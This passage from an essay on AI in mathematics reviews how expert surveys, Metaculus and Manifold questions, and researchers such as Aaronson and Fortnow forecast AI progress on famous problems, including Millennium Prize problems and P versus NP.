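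The shadow evaluations show that this skill had not carried over far enough by the summer of 2026, at least for two projects. They don't show that the gap is growing, because that would require comparable tests at different dates. METR found that time horizons grow at similar rates in different fields but from very different levels, which suggests a long delay for some kinds of work rather than a permanent barrier. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly, which will give a more direct answer.

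### Choosing what to ask

Better answers would remove the need for steering, but someone would still have to choose the question. Usage data can make these two roles hard to separate. In the typical Claude Code session, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. But Anthropic counted choosing the goal, choosing the approach and defining a finished job as planning. If models take over only the choice of approach, the human share of planning could fall a lot without reaching zero.

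Choosing a good question takes several kinds of judgement. Schwartz thinks models are creative but lack taste, by which he means a sense of which research directions might succeed. This is partly prediction, which a model could learn from the outcomes of earlier research. A model may also get better at predicting what specialists will find interesting. But whether a question is worth the money depends on what people want to know or do, and a model can't settle that by solving harder problems.

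The time people spend choosing questions and deciding whether the answers are useful limits how much faster research can become. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to this problem. If those tasks take a fifth of a project and AI makes the rest a hundred times faster, the whole project becomes only about 4.8 times faster.

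## Forecasts by researchers and how they have fared

A prediction about what AI will solve is weaker evidence than a solved problem or a measured trend. But many people published predictions before the results of 2026, so we can check them. Most of these people didn't specify how much human help they were allowing for, so their predictions don't bear on the one-shot forecast.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms

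In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI is to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the question's wording. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the respondents were 277 experts, 1,022 members of the public and 58 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030, according to Bazir, and a 60% chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

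OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem about a year after the survey. Spreading the 20% evenly over the years to the end of 2030 gives a chance of about 4% for the first year. The result doesn't prove the experts wrong, but it was ten times as likely under a forecast of 40% for that year. "Substantially assist" puts no limit on human help, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also count, even with Alpöge's guidance.

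Earlier surveys of machine-learning researchers are less informative. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that included the milestone "Prove math theorems". The median date for a 50% chance was 21.8 years away, but only two people in the panel sample gave such a date, one 3.5 years away and the other 40. AI Impacts has since run larger surveys, and in 2023 it recruited from twice as many conferences as in 2022. It fits a curve to each person's answers and combines the curves into one forecast.

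Some questions on forecasting platforms restrict human help. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires a peer-reviewed paper about a Millennium problem. In January 2025 the median answer was December 2033. By June 2026, a month after OpenAI's unit distance result, the median had moved to December 2035. Forecasters became more pessimistic just before the first such proof, though the stored copies of the page never show more than 18 of them.

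Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* has the most explicit rule on human help. People may set up the system, curate public training data and check formatting, but they may add "no new mathematical insights". Even so, a judge would find Navier–Stokes hard to decide, because the rule doesn't list redirecting agents during the run as permitted help and the dispute over training data is unresolved.

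Other questions are looser. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* refers to a single AI system producing the proof, and its *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* requires the AI to be the principal solver. Two Metaculus questions ask about the same kind of event, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) and clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*.

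| Question | Date of estimate | Estimate | Limit on human help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP: solve or substantially assist | Aug–Sep 2025 | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | None | Happened in 2026 |
| isinlor: AI solves the next one | Nov 2025 | 38% | "By AI" | Navier–Stokes was next |
| clearthis and Caracoa: before July 2025 | Before July 2025 | 1% | "An AI system" | Did not happen |
| Metaculus: AI alone, with a peer-reviewed paper | June 2026 | Median December 2035 | "Operating independently" | Proof in 2026, independence disputable |
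| Manifold: which year | July 2025 | 55% for 2025–2029 | No mathematical insights from people | Proof in 2026, compliance disputable |
| Manifold: before 2030 | July 2025 | 31% | "A single AI system" | Proof in 2026, from about 10,000 agents |
| Manifold: before 2032 | May 2025 | 39% | AI is the principal solver | Probably met, apart from publication |

The two Manifold estimates from July 2025 cover almost the same event, yet one is nearly twice the other, so we shouldn't read much into any single number. None of the questions limits how many messages people may send, so we can use them to judge whether forecasters underestimated AI, but not whether forecasters were wrong about single prompts.

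### What mathematicians and AI researchers expected

In February 2026, during the first round of First Proof, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* described AI as "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems". This fairly described the public models, which solved only two of First Proof's ten questions, but it predicted the rest of the year poorly. An OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem three months later, and Navier–Stokes followed in September. Daniel Litt, who complained in the article that people online had vastly overhyped every result so far, later told Scientific American that the models' performance in that round was "higher than I expected".

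Timothy Gowers made a more successful prediction in May. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), he bet that progress would not level off and that AI would soon solve many more problems. OpenAI released its 372 results less than five months later. According to a footnote in the same paper, the unit distance proof was "first mathematically generated in one shot", and people and Codex then improved only the exposition. The case Gowers extrapolated from is therefore relevant to the one-shot forecast, but his bet did not require later solutions to come from one prompt.

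People with access to the best models were surprised too. Noam Brown said of OpenAI's September run on the Millennium problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026). He said this after the run had succeeded, when low expectations made the success more impressive, so his remark is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded beforehand. But OpenAI added most of the agents only after the Euler result, which is consistent with low initial expectations.

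In 2006 Bill Gasarch, a complexity theorist, expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by 2011, which was too early. In 2016 he expected one by 2026 and was right. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, but OpenAI released its proof that October. The Metaculus forecasters had also moved their date later just before the problem was solved.

### The proofs that VP and VNP differ

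P versus NP is now the most prominent open problem on which experts disagree about AI's prospects. AI settled an algebraic version of it in November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs that VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*).

VP and VNP are classes of polynomials. Roughly, VP contains those that a computer can evaluate with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications. VNP contains polynomials that are sums of exponentially many terms, each easy to evaluate. The standard example compares the determinant and the permanent of a square grid of numbers. If the rows are (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In a larger grid, both functions multiply one entry from each row and column in every possible way and add up the products, differing only in the signs. There is a fast method for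 the determinant, but the new proofs show that no method that only adds and multiplies is fast for the permanent.

Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* grid takes at least about *n* to the power (log *n*)^(1/3) operations. The exponent grows very slowly but without limit, so the number of operations eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. With logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored, the exponent is 2 when *n* is 256 and reaches 3 only when *n* is about 134 million. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*), so the true difficulty may be far greater than either proof shows.

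Both proofs end with diagonalization, an old technique that constructs something different from every item on a list. A long-running research programme had tried to separate the determinant from the permanent with algebraic geometry, but Computational Complexity notes that Anthropic's proof uses essentially none. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the proof and wrote both the paper and its Lean version, while Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. The model may have solved the problem from a single prompt, but Faisal doesn't say how many messages people sent it.

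The proofs do not settle P versus NP, because ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes Computational Complexity, gives an example of how logical and algebraic circuits differ. Deciding whether even a very shallow logical circuit can output "true" is as hard as any problem in NP, but deciding whether an algebraic circuit's polynomial is ever nonzero is easy, because one can test it with random numbers. A bound on algebraic circuits therefore needn't hold for logical ones. Varun Kanade of Oxford, whose comments 张 relays from New Scientist, also thinks P versus NP still needs new methods.

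### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

The P versus NP problem was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest in all of mathematics. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, agrees with him that finding solutions can be much harder than checking them (P ≠ NP), but they disagree about how soon anyone will prove it.

On 24 November Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related conjecture about how slow some algorithms must be, then raised it by one point after the VP proofs. He wrote "Who the hell knows?" about when a proof would come. OpenAI released two more results that evening. The next day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), he wrote that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever", that a proof was not far off.

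One of the new results was about multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices, or grids of numbers. The school method takes about *n*³ multiplications, and Volker Strassen reduced this to about *n*^2.81 in the late 1960s. In October OpenAI found a method that takes about *n*^2.25, and in November it proved that no method can use a lower power. The other new result gave a similar limit for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. Proving P ≠ NP also requires showing that no faster method exists, and Aaronson had never expected the matrix result to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP itself.

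In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that he won't see a proof that P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network with every possible setting of its weights. Researchers can't yet explain why neural networks work as well as they do, and Fortnow sees no good approach to a proof. He compares using language models on the problem to "getting many cavemen working together to get to the moon".

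A reader named Patrick replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months. People could once have made Fortnow's argument about Kepler's conjecture on the densest way to pack spheres, because a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. Mathematicians eventually proved the conjecture with techniques that did not exist in Kepler's time.

Patrick is right that having to rule out infinitely many cases isn't decisive, because the VP and matrix proofs each rule out infinitely many algorithms, though only of a restricted algebraic kind. Fortnow's point about missing techniques is stronger, because nobody has shown how to extend the new proofs to general computation. But experts seem to be bad at predicting how soon a technique will be found. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote of one result that week that he had never thought he would see anything like it in his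 lifetime (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*).

Fortnow has underestimated AI before. In 2022 he thought it was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. He admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he failed to imagine models finding the proofs themselves within five years. He has given up predicting what AI will prove next, except for P versus NP, which he believes needs new techniques that "AI won't come up with on its own". A proof that depended on an expert's ideas would not refute his claim that AI won't find those techniques on its own.

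The disagreement will be hard to score. Aaronson gave no date, and Fortnow's prediction covers the rest of his life. A proof next year would show that Fortnow was wrong, but another year without one would be little evidence against either of them.

### Why the next forecast may not be too slow

Most of the forecasts that failed in 2025 and 2026 underestimated the speed of progress. Their number overstates the case for making every new forecast earlier, because many of the errors were not independent. LEAP, Metaculus and Manifold all asked about the Millennium problems, so one unexpected success made many forecasts look bad at once. People also tend to retell the predictions that failed most dramatically, and few will remember that Metaculus forecasters correctly gave AI a 1% chance of solving one of these problems before July 2025.

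Forecasts of more gradual progress have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate. Benchmark scores usually rise in steps that forecasters can follow, but a famous problem gives them no partial results to learn from before it is solved.

Researchers have also been wrong about what the answers would be. Many of Aaronson's colleagues were extremely confident that the power of *n* for matrix multiplication would turn out to be 2. In October, an OpenAI model answered a question about quantum computing that Aaronson had helped to pose, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected. Someone who is wrong about whether a statement is true can easily misjudge how long a proof will take, because there may be no proof.

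Forecasters may also overcorrect after a mistake. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), Aaronson recounts that someone at a dinner on 19 November asked him whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and he heard news of the proof the next morning. People who have had that experience may now expect every famous problem to be solved within months, and if the remaining problems are harder, those forecasts will be too early.

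Epoch AI's collection of open problems gives some reason for caution. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026, 10 of the collection's 49 problems had been solved, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI.

| Epoch AI's rating | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 |

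AI alone had solved five of the 40 problems in the lower categories but none of the nine in the top two, where people helped with both of the solved problems. With only nine problems in the top categories, this difference could be chance, and some of the solutions came from models that are already out of date. A better forecasting question than most of those asked so far would be how many of the 39 unsolved problems a named model will solve by a fixed date, each from one published prompt and within a set budget.
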